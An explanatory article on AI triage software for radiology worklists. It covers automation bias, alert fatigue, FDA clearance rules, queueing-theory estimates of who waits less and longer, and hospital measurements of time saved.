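# Automation bias and alert fatigue when AI triage speeds urgent findings to radiologists

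## From scan to signed report: where AI triage enters

Radiologists read medical images such as X-rays and CT scans and write reports that other doctors act on. New examinations wait in a queue called the worklist. Many are routine, but some show urgent problems, such as a bleed in the brain, a clot in the lung, or a blocked artery in a patient having a stroke. AI triage software examines the images before a radiologist does and flags examinations with a suspected urgent finding or moves them up the worklist. US regulators call it computer-aided triage and notification (CADt).

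AI triage is attractive because a scan showing a bleed should not wait behind twenty routine ones. But the software can flag scans faster than people can read, check and sign, and a good share of its flags may be false. This creates two problems, both older than AI in radiology. Automation bias means giving an automated result more weight than it deserves. Alert fatigue means responding more slowly or weakly to alerts after many have been false or needed no action. How much harm either can do depends on where the flag appears in the department's workflow.

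### One head CT, from the scanner to the phone call

Suppose a patient comes to the emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, and the doctor orders a head CT to look for bleeding. After the scan, the images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them for the radiologists' workstations. The examination joins the worklist, and a copy of the images goes to the triage software. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department where every relevant CT follows this route automatically. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), the software analyzes the images in a private cloud and returns the result to the radiologist's workstation.

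Without AI triage, radiologists read examinations roughly in order of arrival. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, allow for one exception, when a radiologist interrupts other work to read a scan that a physician wants seen immediately. Doctors can also mark an order "STAT", but Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, describe such labels as an unreliable guide to urgency. AI triage instead sorts the queue by what the images show. El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide radiology into nine stages from ordering to follow-up, and place worklist prioritisation sixth, just before interpretation.

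Most of the worklist never passes through a given triage product, so it doesn't help with urgent examinations of types it doesn't analyze. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied a lung-clot product at the University of Chicago. Clots were present in 15% of the CT scans ordered to look for them, but those positive scans made up only 0.3% of everything the same radiologists read.

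Eventually a radiologist opens the head CT. In a teaching hospital, the first reader is often a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who writes a preliminary report for a senior radiologist to review. The senior radiologist then signs off on the report, which means finalising it and taking responsibility for it. If there is a bleed, somebody has to tell the emergency doctor, usually by phone and preferably before the report is final. Baltruschat and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, makes the timely reporting of critical results a goal.

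Each of these steps belongs to a different clock.

| Step | Where the AI result can appear | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Scan ends, examination enters the worklist | Nowhere until the analysis finishes | Wait time starts; turnaround time usually starts |
| Examination waits | A mark or a new position in the worklist, a pop-up, a message to the treating team | All clocks run |
| Radiologist opens it | On the workstation, during the reading | Wait time stops |
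| First reader completes a preliminary report | Same | Turnaround time stops in some studies |
| Senior radiologist finalises the report | Same | Turnaround time stops in others |
| Radiologist calls the treating doctor | A direct message may have arrived already | Time to treatment still runs |
| Treatment begins | | Time to treatment stops |

Wait time is used here as defined in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Triage software affects this measure most directly. Turnaround time also includes reading the scan and writing the report, which take just as long when the scan moves up the queue. Time to treatment adds everything that happens after the report, including the call, the decision and the wait for a free operating room. A large saving in wait time can therefore make very little difference to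 time to treatment.

Studies of turnaround time stop the clock at different points. Thompson and colleagues in Chicago measured from the end of the scan to the first reader's sign-off on a preliminary report. A hospital that measures to the senior radiologist's signature will get longer times for the same patients. The time stamps can also be wrong. The Chicago researchers had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 examinations, almost a third, because the report appeared to precede the end of the scan. A computer had recorded the report time, while staff had entered the scan time by hand. The archive also logged when a radiologist closed an examination but not when anyone opened it, so the researchers could not calculate wait times from those logs. A hospital that plans to judge a triage system by the minutes it saves should check its own logs before switching the system on.

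### Ways of delivering a flag

A busy academic neuroradiology practice tried several methods in turn between September 2017 and March 2019, as *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* recounts. Its brain-bleed software first produced a pop-up widget on side monitors. Later the practice put a mark beside the examination in the worklist, and only in the last phase did it use the mark for reordering, that is, for moving flagged examinations up. (The widget and the mark alone had no effect on how long scans waited.)

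Reordering moves flagged scans up the queue, so a radiologist who takes the next case gets a flagged one without having to notice anything. Patients whose scans move down wait longer, including any with a bleed that the software failed to flag.

A pop-up or side panel alerts the radiologist without changing the order of the worklist. The radiologist has to notice the alert, decide it is worth acting on, and then either finish the current scan or leave it for the flagged one. Mastrianni and colleagues treat these two responses separately, as "non-preemptive" and "preemptive", because they lead to different waits. Makers of triage software often assume that radiologists will switch immediately, but some prefer not to. Each interruption also disrupts the radiologist's work, whether or not the flag is correct.

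An alert can bypass the radiologist. In stroke care, according to *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?*, software may notify radiologists, hub centres (the larger hospitals that take in stroke patients from smaller ones) or the team that would remove the clot. Preparations can then start before anyone has read the scan, but they are based on a result that no radiologist has confirmed. If the flag is false, someone must be responsible for telling the people preparing to stand down.

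Whichever method a hospital picks, the flag tends to stay visible after the scan has been prioritized. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, the radiologist had the software's single yes-or-no result for the whole examination available while interpreting every case. So a tool for deciding which scan to open first becomes something like a second opinion without reasons once the scan is open. This is how AI triage moves from El Rai's sixth stage into the seventh, interpretation, where automation bias can cause harm.

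### How many flags are true

Sensitivity is how often the software flags an examination that has the finding, and specificity is how often it leaves an examination without the finding unflagged. A radiologist looking at a flag needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged examinations that have the finding.

Take 1,000 head CTs, of which 10% show a bleed, and software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

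| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software catches 90 of the 100 bleeds and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 900 scans without a bleed, which makes another 90. Of 180 flags, then, half are false, although both accuracy figures were 90%. The reason is that scans without a bleed are nine times as common, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the rest. With prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$,

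$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\, Se}{\pi\, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}.$$

If only 1% of the scans show a bleed, the same software produces 9 true flags and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to about 8%. A hospital that extends a product from emergency patients to routine outpatients is likely to see a larger share of false flags.

These round numbers are close to real ones. Aidoc's BriefCase, the lung-clot product in Chicago, had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%. With clots in 15% of scans, this implies that about 61% of flags are true. But the confidence interval for specificity ran from 82.2% to 95.1%, and at the low end fewer than half of flags would be true, so even a modest uncertainty in specificity makes it hard to predict how many false flags staff will have to handle.

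### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first met both problems in aviation and other industries. In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as overreliance, when people stop monitoring or let the automated result replace their own judgement. Automation bias is a kind of misuse. Alert fatigue can lead to what they called disuse, the neglect of automation, which they found is commonly caused by false alarms. They put much of the blame on designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is, the same problem as in the 1% calculation above.

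The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias in the same decade, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong automated result. For example, the software flags a speck of harmless calcium in the brain, and the radiologist, now expecting a bleed, reports one. The patient may then get a repeat scan or lose a blood thinner that he needed. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. The software might miss a thin bleed along the inside of the skull, and the radiologist might then read the scan a little faster than usual and sign it as normal.

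A radiologist could make an error of commission on 90 of the 1,000 scans and an error of omission on 10. Radiologists who read each scan on its merits will correct the software in both cases, but experiments on readers are needed to learn how often they fail to do so. The 10 possible omissions are probably more dangerous, because a false report of a bleed tends to attract further attention and a normal report does not.

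Alert fatigue instead does its harm among the 90 bleeds in the table that the software flagged correctly. If half the pop-ups are false, staff learn to finish what they are doing first or to click the box away, so they respond slowly to the true flags too.

Automation bias leads staff to give the software's output too much weight, while alert fatigue leads them to give it too little, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Telling staff to treat every flag as real until disproved will speed up their response but make errors of commission more likely. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms, but more bleeds then go unflagged, and each could lead to an error of omission.

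Automation bias and alert fatigue can still occur in the same department, and a single radiologist could show both. In the example, half of the flags are correct, and 810 of the 820 unflagged scans (98.8%) have no bleed. Anyone who works with such software for a few months will learn to discount its flags and to trust the absence of one. Both lessons are sound up to a point, since the chance of a bleed drops from 10% to 1.2% when no flag appears. Automation bias begins when the reader relaxes more than that drop justifies, or relaxes about findings the software never tested for. Brain-bleed software, for example, gives no information about a tumour or a skull fracture on the same scan.

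### What the FDA clears these devices to do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, has a separate category for AI triage. Under section 892.2080 of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the device notifies a designated list of clinicians that time-sensitive images are ready for review. It does not mark or highlight any location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. It runs alongside the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". FDA's *Product Classification* database adds that the device provides no information from the image analysis other than triage and notification.

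In principle, therefore, radiologists should open a flagged scan sooner but should not report a bleed because of the flag. Nor should they skip reading a scan, or handle it any differently, because it has no flag.

The FDA's evidence requirements follow the same logic. A manufacturer must test the accuracy of the software alone and show "effective triage", and the regulation's example of this is faster review of the prioritised images. The label must warn of situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. The triage section does not require proof that readers perform better with the device than without it, although a neighbouring section of the eCFR does for software that detects and characterises findings. Leaving out this requirement would be reasonable if the flag disappeared when the radiologist opened the scan, but it often stays visible. Clearance alone is therefore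 poor evidence about automation bias, and a hospital has to get that evidence another way.

Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA wrote in November 2025 that the agency had cleared more than 87 triage devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) gives a newer count, based on the FDA's list of AI devices with decisions up to June 2026. The list included 86 authorisations under QAS, the main product code for triage software. The first, granted in 2018, was for software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery, and the other 85 were later clearances. A second code under the same regulation, QFM, covers prioritisation software for lesions. It had 40 clearances by June 2026, according to *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions*, a copy of FDA data published by the consultancy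 Innolitics. The two codes together account for about 125 authorisations.

There are fewer distinct products than that, because each new version or added finding can have its own authorisation. Alshahrani found that Aidoc's 35 entries across the whole AI list covered six product names. Not all the clearances rest on measured time. In its *Product Classification* entry for QFM, the FDA bases effective triage on high accuracy, with an area under the curve above 95%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%.

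In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt these devices from review before sale. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency thought an exemption would be against the public interest and beyond its legal power. Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI, had petitioned for the exemption. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the company argued that radiologists readily notice changes in such software by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, saying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of the disease agree until the software's output has already led to a misdiagnosis.

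## Calculating who waits less and who waits longer

When a radiologist opens a flagged scan early, some other scan waits longer. Before buying a triage product, a hospital can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how many minutes each group of patients would gain or lose. FDA researchers have written two free programs for this. QuCAD, which Thompson and colleagues presented in 2023, handles one triage product that looks for one condition. Multi-QuCAD, which Mastrianni and colleagues presented in 2025, handles several products and conditions in the same worklist.

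Manufacturers can use these programs too. *QuCAD*, FDA's description of the first tool, recommends it for estimating time savings, which help to show the "effective triage" that clearance requires. Some of the time savings quoted in a sales presentation may therefore come from a simulation, and a buyer should ask how busy the simulated department was.

### What goes into the models

In both models, scans arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), so three may arrive within five minutes and then none for half an hour. The researchers assume that read times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reads are shorter than average and a few are much longer. Traffic intensity, the reading work that arrives divided by reading capacity, measures how busy the department is. At 0.8, a lone radiologist spends 80% of the time reading.

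The programs then simulate patients one at a time. They randomly assign each patient a disease status, a read time and a flag or no flag, with odds that depend on disease prevalence and the software's accuracy. The same patient enters two copies of the department. In one, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and in the other, flagged scans go first. The difference between the patient's two waits is the time saved or added. Both teams checked the simulated averages against formulas.

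QuCAD has up to three priority classes, with emergencies first, then flagged scans, then unflagged ones. Patients with the disease saved about as much time when half of all scans were emergencies as when none were, probably because emergencies cause similar delays with and without the software. Staffing affected the time saved much more. The journal version, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), concluded that triage software helps most where radiologists are few and busy.

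### A worked example with one radiologist

We return to the 1,000 head CTs with 180 flags, half of them false, and 10 missed bleeds among the 820 unflagged scans. We assume that one radiologist reads them all and that, on average, a read takes 10 minutes and a new scan arrives every 12.5 minutes. Traffic intensity $\rho$ is then 10/12.5, or 0.8.

Without AI, and with exponential read times of mean $S$, the average wait is

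$$W = S\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 40 \text{ minutes.}$$

Patients wait 40 minutes even though the radiologist is idle a fifth of the time. The idle time comes when no scans are waiting, and the radiologist cannot save it for the next rush.

With reordering switched on, the radiologist always finishes the current scan, then takes the flagged scan that has waited longest, and opens an unflagged scan only when no flagged one is waiting. Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, give a short derivation of the average waits.

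A newly flagged scan first has to wait for the radiologist to finish the current read. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and an exponential read has 10 minutes left on average no matter how long it has already lasted. (This is a peculiarity of the exponential distribution.) The average delay from the current read, $R$, is therefore 8 minutes. The new scan also has to wait for flagged scans already in the queue. Flagged scans are 18% of arrivals, so they take up $\rho_+ = 0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$ of the radiologist's time, and clearing the ones ahead takes $\rho_+ W_+$ minutes on average. This gives

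$$W_+ = R + \rho_+ W_+ .$$

An unflagged scan waits for the current read, for every scan ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. With $\rho_-$ for the share of the radiologist's time that unflagged scans take up,

$$W_- = R + \rho_+ W_+ + \rho_- W_- + \rho_+ W_- .$$

Solving the two equations, and using $\rho = \rho_+ + \rho_-$, gives

$$W_+ = \frac{R}{1-\rho_+} = \frac{8}{0.856} \approx 9.3, \qquad W_- = \frac{R}{(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho)} = \frac{8}{0.856 \times 0.2} \approx 46.7 .$$

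Equations 4 and 5 in Mastrianni and colleagues' paper are the same result for any number of priority classes.

Flagged patients wait about 9.3 minutes instead of 40, and unflagged patients wait 46.7. The average over all patients, $0.18 \times 9.3 + 0.82 \times 46.7$, is still 40 minutes. The radiologist works through the backlog at the same speed in any order, so a new order only shifts waiting from some patients to others. Virtamo attributes this general rule to Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of queueing theory.

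The rule holds only if the order doesn't depend on how long the reads take. *The M/G/1 priority system*, another set of teaching notes, analyzes the case where the shortest job always goes first. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, the average wait drops from 4 service times to 1.88, which here would mean from 40 minutes to about 19. AI triage sorts by suspected disease, so it brings no such gain. If flagged scans take longer to read than the rest, moving them up raises the overall average wait slightly.

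Because the software makes errors, waits by disease differ from waits by flag. Of the 100 patients with a bleed, the 90 whom the software flags wait 9.3 minutes and the 10 whom it misses wait 46.7. Their average wait is 13.1 minutes, about 27 minutes shorter than without the software, and a hospital would likely report that sort of figure. However, the 10 missed patients wait 6.7 minutes longer than they would have without the software. Patients without a bleed wait about 43 minutes on average, 3 more than before, although the 90 flagged by mistake are seen half an hour sooner for no medical reason.

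I know of no department that runs at exactly 0.8 all day, so here are the same waits for other loads.

| Traffic intensity | Everyone, without AI | Flagged | Unflagged, including missed bleeds | All bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 9.3 | 46.7 | 13.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10.7 | 107.4 | 20.4 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 11.5 | 229.2 | 33.2 |

(Average waits in minutes, for one radiologist who finishes the scan in hand.)

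The software's benefit and harm both grow as a department gets busier. In a quiet department, it saves patients with a bleed about 4 minutes, because there is hardly any queue. In a busy one, at 0.95, it saves them more than two and a half hours, but a patient whose bleed the software misses waits 39 minutes longer than before.

All these figures assume exponential read times. If every read took exactly 10 minutes, $R$ and every wait in the table would halve, though the proportions would stay the same. The formulas also describe long-run averages at a constant load. A real department's load varies within a day, and a queue at a load of 0.95 takes far longer than a day to settle, so the bottom row is a better guide to the direction of the changes than to their size.

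The number of radiologists changes the result even when each is equally busy. Suppose two radiologists share a worklist with twice as many scans. Both are still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait without AI falls from 40 minutes to about 18, because a new scan can go to whichever radiologist finishes first. The software then saves patients with a bleed about 12 minutes instead of 27.

The example is close to one in the 2023 QuCAD paper, which also has 10-minute reads and a prevalence of 10%, with slightly different accuracy. The paper's text gives the saving as "about an hour" for one radiologist at 0.8. That cannot be right, since patients wait only 40 minutes to begin with, and the paper's own summary plot shows roughly 36. Thompson and colleagues also convert minutes into outcomes for stroke patients. They use a meta-analysis in which 3.9% of patients end up with less disability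 for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated, and extrapolate linearly, so that 40 minutes would help about 11%. The conversion holds only if every minute saved in the worklist makes treatment start a minute earlier.

### Finishing the scan in hand or dropping it

Most of a flagged patient's 9.3 minutes goes on waiting for the radiologist to finish a scan that is already open. If the radiologist instead drops an unflagged scan as soon as a flag appears, and returns to it later, the flagged patient waits only for other flagged scans:

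$$W_+ = S\,\frac{\rho_+}{1-\rho_+} = 10 \times \frac{0.144}{0.856} \approx 1.7 \text{ minutes.}$$

Unflagged scans still wait 46.7 minutes before a radiologist first opens them, and interruptions to read flagged scans then add an average of 1.7 minutes. Including these interruptions, patients with a bleed wait about 6.4 minutes on average instead of 13.1.

So interrupting saves them almost 7 more minutes, but the radiologist breaks off about 118 reads for every 1,000 scans, half of them for a false flag. In the models, the radiologist resumes the old scan exactly where the reading stopped, without losing any time. That is optimistic, since someone who returns to a half-read scan may well reread parts of it or forget what was already checked.

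Whether radiologists interrupt an unflagged scan to read a flagged one matters less as the department gets busier. In simulations, Mastrianni and colleagues found that interrupting produced savings and delays 1.25 times as large as not interrupting at a traffic intensity (ρ) of 0.8, and that the ratio approached 1 in a very congested clinic. In the simple example, the ratio is $1/\rho$, which gives 1.25 at 0.8 and 1.05 at 0.95. When the queue is long, a flagged scan is often already waiting, so the radiologist is less often in the middle of an unflagged one.

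Two errors in the 2025 paper could mislead anyone who repeats these calculations. The paper describes one term in equations 4 and 5 as the variance of the read times, but it should be the average of the squared read time, which is twice as large for exponential reads. (The paper's later definitions of the term are correct.) Equations 2 and 3 are presented as applying to a radiologist who finishes the current scan before starting an urgent one, but with equal read times they give 1.7 and 48.4 minutes in this example, which are the waits for a radiologist who interrupts the current scan. This second error seems to come from the paper's source, *Effects of the Queue Discipline on System Performance* (2023), an article on freight transport that gives the highest-priority class the same wait with and without interruptions. The simulations seem unaffected by it, since their ratio of 1.25 agrees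 with equations 4 and 5.

### Adding the time to check false flags

So far, the calculation has included no extra reading time from reordering. But false flags add reading time, because the radiologist has to search for a bleed that isn't there before ruling it out. If each of the 90 false flags adds 1.2 minutes, the radiologist spends an extra 108 minutes per 1,000 scans, and the average read rises from 10 minutes to 10.108.

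A 1% increase has little effect at a traffic intensity of 0.8. If read times are still exponential, the average wait over all patients rises by about 2.7 minutes, from 40 to 42.7. At 0.95, the same checking adds about 54 minutes, raising the average from 190 to 244, because the radiologist had only 5% of capacity to spare and the checks use a fifth of it.

This calculation spreads the extra work evenly over all scans. Assigning it to the flagged scans, where it occurs and which are read first, gives slightly larger increases of 3.1 and 57 minutes. At 0.95, the checks add about 24 seconds to the wait for flagged patients and about 69 minutes for unflagged patients. A hospital that tracked only its flagged cases would hardly notice the change, even though patients with missed bleeds would be in the unflagged group.

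If the radiologist lost one minute at each of the 118 interrupted reads, the interruptions would add slightly more work than checking the false flags would. Whether any of this happens depends on how long checks take in practice, which probably varies with the finding and the reader.

### Testing the single-product model in Chicago

Thompson and colleagues in Chicago tested QuCAD against the records of the lung-clot product. They estimated how busy the department was from 527,234 entries in the image archive. Because they had no opening times for examinations, they used the time between closing one examination and closing the next as the read time. They did this only for residents, who tend to read one case after another, and left out gaps of more than an hour.

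Residents spent an average of 12.1 minutes on a lung-clot scan that showed a clot, 11.4 on one that didn't, and 6.1 on any other examination. A new examination arrived every 2.17 minutes during work hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. QuCAD assumes that the software analyzes every examination in the queue, but here it analyzed only a small share of them. The researchers therefore counted examinations outside the product's scope as correctly unflagged, which lowered the false-positive rate from about 10% to 0.206%.

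| | Observed turnaround before AI | With AI | Observed saving (95% interval) | Predicted saving (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Off-hours | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |

(Minutes from the end of the scan to the first reader's sign-off, for patients with a clot. The prediction assumes three radiologists.)

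The model correctly predicted that the same software in the same hospital would save much time during work hours and almost none at other times. The difference is due to load. With three radiologists, the measured arrivals and read times imply a traffic intensity of about 0.94 in work hours and 0.64 in off-hours.

But the agreement depends heavily on the assumption that three radiologists were available. Time stamps could not show the actual number, and the department's radiologists estimated three or four. With four, the model predicted almost no time saving during work hours, which contradicts the observations. With two in off-hours and slightly slower arrivals, it predicted a saving of nearly an hour. The off-hours result is also a weak test, because any prediction between an 11-minute delay and a 17-minute saving would have fallen inside the observed interval. The study also compared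 periods before and after the software was introduced, and the "after" period began around December 2019, so the pandemic may have changed the workload while the software was in use.

The data supported the assumptions about randomness fairly well. An exponential curve fitted the arrival times almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. It fitted the read times of examinations outside the product's scope equally well. Each resident had read few scans with a clot, and the fit for those read times was only moderate (0.72).

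With these inputs, the lung-clot software would flag only about 0.5% of the examinations in the worklist. Moving so few up delays the rest by about 1%, even after accounting for the longer read times of flagged examinations. The delay in the worked example is 6.7 minutes because the software there analyzes every scan and flags 18% of them. A single product in a large mixed worklist therefore lengthens other patients' waits only slightly, but the delays can build up as a hospital adds products.

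### Several products, and conditions that none of them looks for

Mastrianni and colleagues studied this build-up with brain scans. Their worklist held patients with three conditions, which they ranked for the experiment from most to least urgent: a blocked large artery, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain), and a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its tough outer covering).

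One radiologist read every scan, at 30 minutes each and usually at a traffic intensity of 0.8. CT angiograms, which use a contrast dye to show the arteries, made up 30% of scans, and 12.5% of them showed a blocked artery. The other 70% were plain CTs, of which 21% showed a subdural bleed and 5.3% a subarachnoid bleed. The researchers assumed the 30/70 split because they found no published figure. They averaged the accuracy of 12 FDA-cleared products for blocked arteries (sensitivity 92.4%, specificity 91.4%) and 12 for brain bleeds (93.6% and 93.4%).

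They then compared two ways of ordering the flagged scans. Under the "priority" protocol, all flagged scans go to the front and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. Under the "hierarchical" protocol, scans flagged for a blocked artery go ahead of scans flagged for a subdural bleed. No software looked for subarachnoid bleeds. The paper plots its results as curves, but equations 4 and 5 give average waits from the same inputs. The averages here assume that the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one.

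| Condition | No AI | Artery software only | Both products, shared class | Both products, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| Subdural bleed | 120 | 126 | 37 | 38 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 126 | 139 | 140 |

(Average waits in minutes.)

With the first product, patients with either kind of bleed wait about 6 minutes longer. With the second, patients with a subdural bleed wait well over an hour less, and patients with a blocked artery wait only slightly longer. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than a subdural bleed, wait about 20 minutes longer than they did without AI, or about 24 minutes longer if the radiologist interrupts reads for flags.

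Ranking the flagged patients makes little difference to patients without a flag, because it only reorders those already ahead of them. Compared with giving all flagged patients the same priority, ranking shortens the wait by about 4 minutes for patients with a blocked artery and lengthens it by about 1 minute for patients with a subdural bleed.

A hospital that measured only the two targeted conditions would see much shorter waits and no harm. This example is somewhat artificial, though, because the accuracy figures come from software for brain bleeds in general, which would normally be meant to catch subarachnoid bleeds too. The delay applies more plausibly to urgent conditions that the installed products are not designed to detect.

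False flags can help patients whose condition the software doesn't target. As the researchers made the subdural software flag more scans by mistake, some of those scans happened to show a subarachnoid bleed, and the delay for that group shrank and eventually became a time saving. A made-up worklist with nine conditions and four products showed a smaller effect of the same kind. A more accurate product can therefore leave patients outside its target worse off, though this is a poor reason to want false flags.

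#### Choosing the threshold

The researchers also varied the artery software's threshold for flagging a scan. With a very strict threshold, it flags almost nothing and saves no time. As the threshold loosens, it catches more blocked arteries, and each one it catches avoids a long wait among the unflagged scans. Past a certain point, the extra flags are mostly false and delay the true ones. Patients with a blocked artery did best at a false-positive rate near 0.2, where the software flagged about a fifth of the angiograms without a blockage. At that rate, patients with a subdural bleed, which no software looked for in this experiment, waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software flagged every angiogram, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

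Under equations 4 and 5, with a standard bell-curve model of the software's accuracy, raising the rate from the cleared products' average of 0.086 to 0.2 saves patients with a blocked artery only about 4 more minutes out of an average wait of two hours. It also more than doubles the number of false flags. The gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers set their thresholds too strictly. The calculation also assumes that false flags take no time to check and don't change how the radiologist responds to later flags, so it is bound to favour a looser threshold than a real department would want.

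Thresholds for different products also interact. When both products were running and the artery software was set so strictly that it flagged nothing, patients with a blocked artery waited longer than they would have without AI, because scans flagged for subdural bleeds were read before theirs. Ranking blocked arteries first could not help, since ranking applies only to flagged scans.

#### Limits of the multi-product model

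Nobody has yet confirmed the multi-product results in a hospital. Doing so would require knowing every condition in a worklist, and when each examination entered the list, when a radiologist opened it and when the report was complete. Mastrianni and colleagues say that collecting these data was beyond their control. The Chicago test gives them some confidence, but it covered one product and measured the effect only on the patients that product was meant to help. The delay to everyone else, which is the new part of the model, has been calculated but not measured.

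The model also treats scans and conditions as independent. But a patient with a suspected stroke may have a plain CT and then an angiogram, and one condition can make another more likely. The researchers expect repeat scans to affect both copies of the department equally and so cancel out, which is reasonable for averages. They leave correlated conditions to future work.

According to FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, which added multi-QuCAD in May 2026, only simulated results, not formulas, are available for several common situations, such as when two or more radiologists each finish the scan they are reading before turning to a flagged one. A hospital can still simulate its own department if it can supply arrival rates, read times, staffing, prevalence and the accuracy of each product. Adding or removing one radiologist reversed the prediction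 in Chicago, so the hospital should run the simulation for every staffing level on its rota.

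## Time savings measured in hospitals

The queueing models predict that triage software saves a lot of time in busy departments and almost none in quiet ones. Hospitals have timed real deployments since about 2018, and the measured savings range from none to several days. Much of that spread comes from how the hospital delivered the flag, how long its scans already waited to be read, and what the researchers compared.

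### Pop-ups and reordering

The practice that tried a pop-up, then a mark in the worklist, then reordering was at the University of Texas Southwestern in Dallas, where O'Neill and colleagues ran the study. Once flagged head CTs moved up the worklist, they waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones almost 16, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. Scans ordered as routine gained most. They normally sit at the bottom of the queue, and waiting made up more than 90% of their turnaround time, against a little over 60% for STAT scans. (The abstract in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* puts the unflagged wait at 15.45 minutes with a confidence interval that ends at 15.38, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint.)

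The four minutes are a gap between flagged and unflagged scans, which can be larger than the time that flagged patients actually saved. Reordering pushes unflagged scans back, and the gap counts their delay as part of the benefit. If a share $f$ of the worklist has a flag, and reordering leaves the overall average wait unchanged, then

$$\text{saving} = (1-f)\times\text{gap}.$$

In the earlier worked example, with 18% of scans flagged, the gap is 37.4 minutes, but flagged patients save only 30.7 minutes. The two figures are closer when flagged scans are a small part of a mixed worklist. Two Wisconsin radiologists, Stacy O'Connor and Manav Bhalla, pointed out in a commentary that the Dallas study also covered only head CTs without contrast dye, read in normal working hours.

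A larger study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a pop-up alert that did not reorder the worklist. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,954 head CTs in two phases. Radiologists read without the software's results in May and June 2021, and with them from late September to early December. The average turnaround time for scans with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.11).

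This is good evidence that the pop-up brought no dramatic improvement, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The first phase included about 74 scans a day and the second about 95. If those counts reflect how busy the department was, waits should have grown between the phases, and a small benefit from the software could have offset that growth. Average turnaround time would also miss the benefit to a patient if a radiologist opened a flagged scan early and phoned the emergency doctor at once, but signed the report at the usual time.

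Accuracy did not improve either. Sensitivity was about the same in both phases, but specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% (P = 0.004), which means that radiologists wrongly reported a bleed on about 7 of every 1,000 bleed-free scans, up from 2. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so might some other difference between early summer and autumn. The abstract also says that the radiologists' positive predictive value rose from 99.0% to 99.7% with AI. The 99.7% cannot be right given the other figures, which imply about 97.5%.

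The Alabama group had a slightly better result with lung clots. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* reports that in the group's 2023 study, led by Steven Rothenberg, AI triage shortened the wait but not the turnaround time. The researchers suggested building the AI into the worklist in future work.

Momin and colleagues (2025) pooled 38 studies of AI triage, covering 138,423 images. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the main result as a 43.7% cut in turnaround time from reordering and a 7.6% cut from passive notification.

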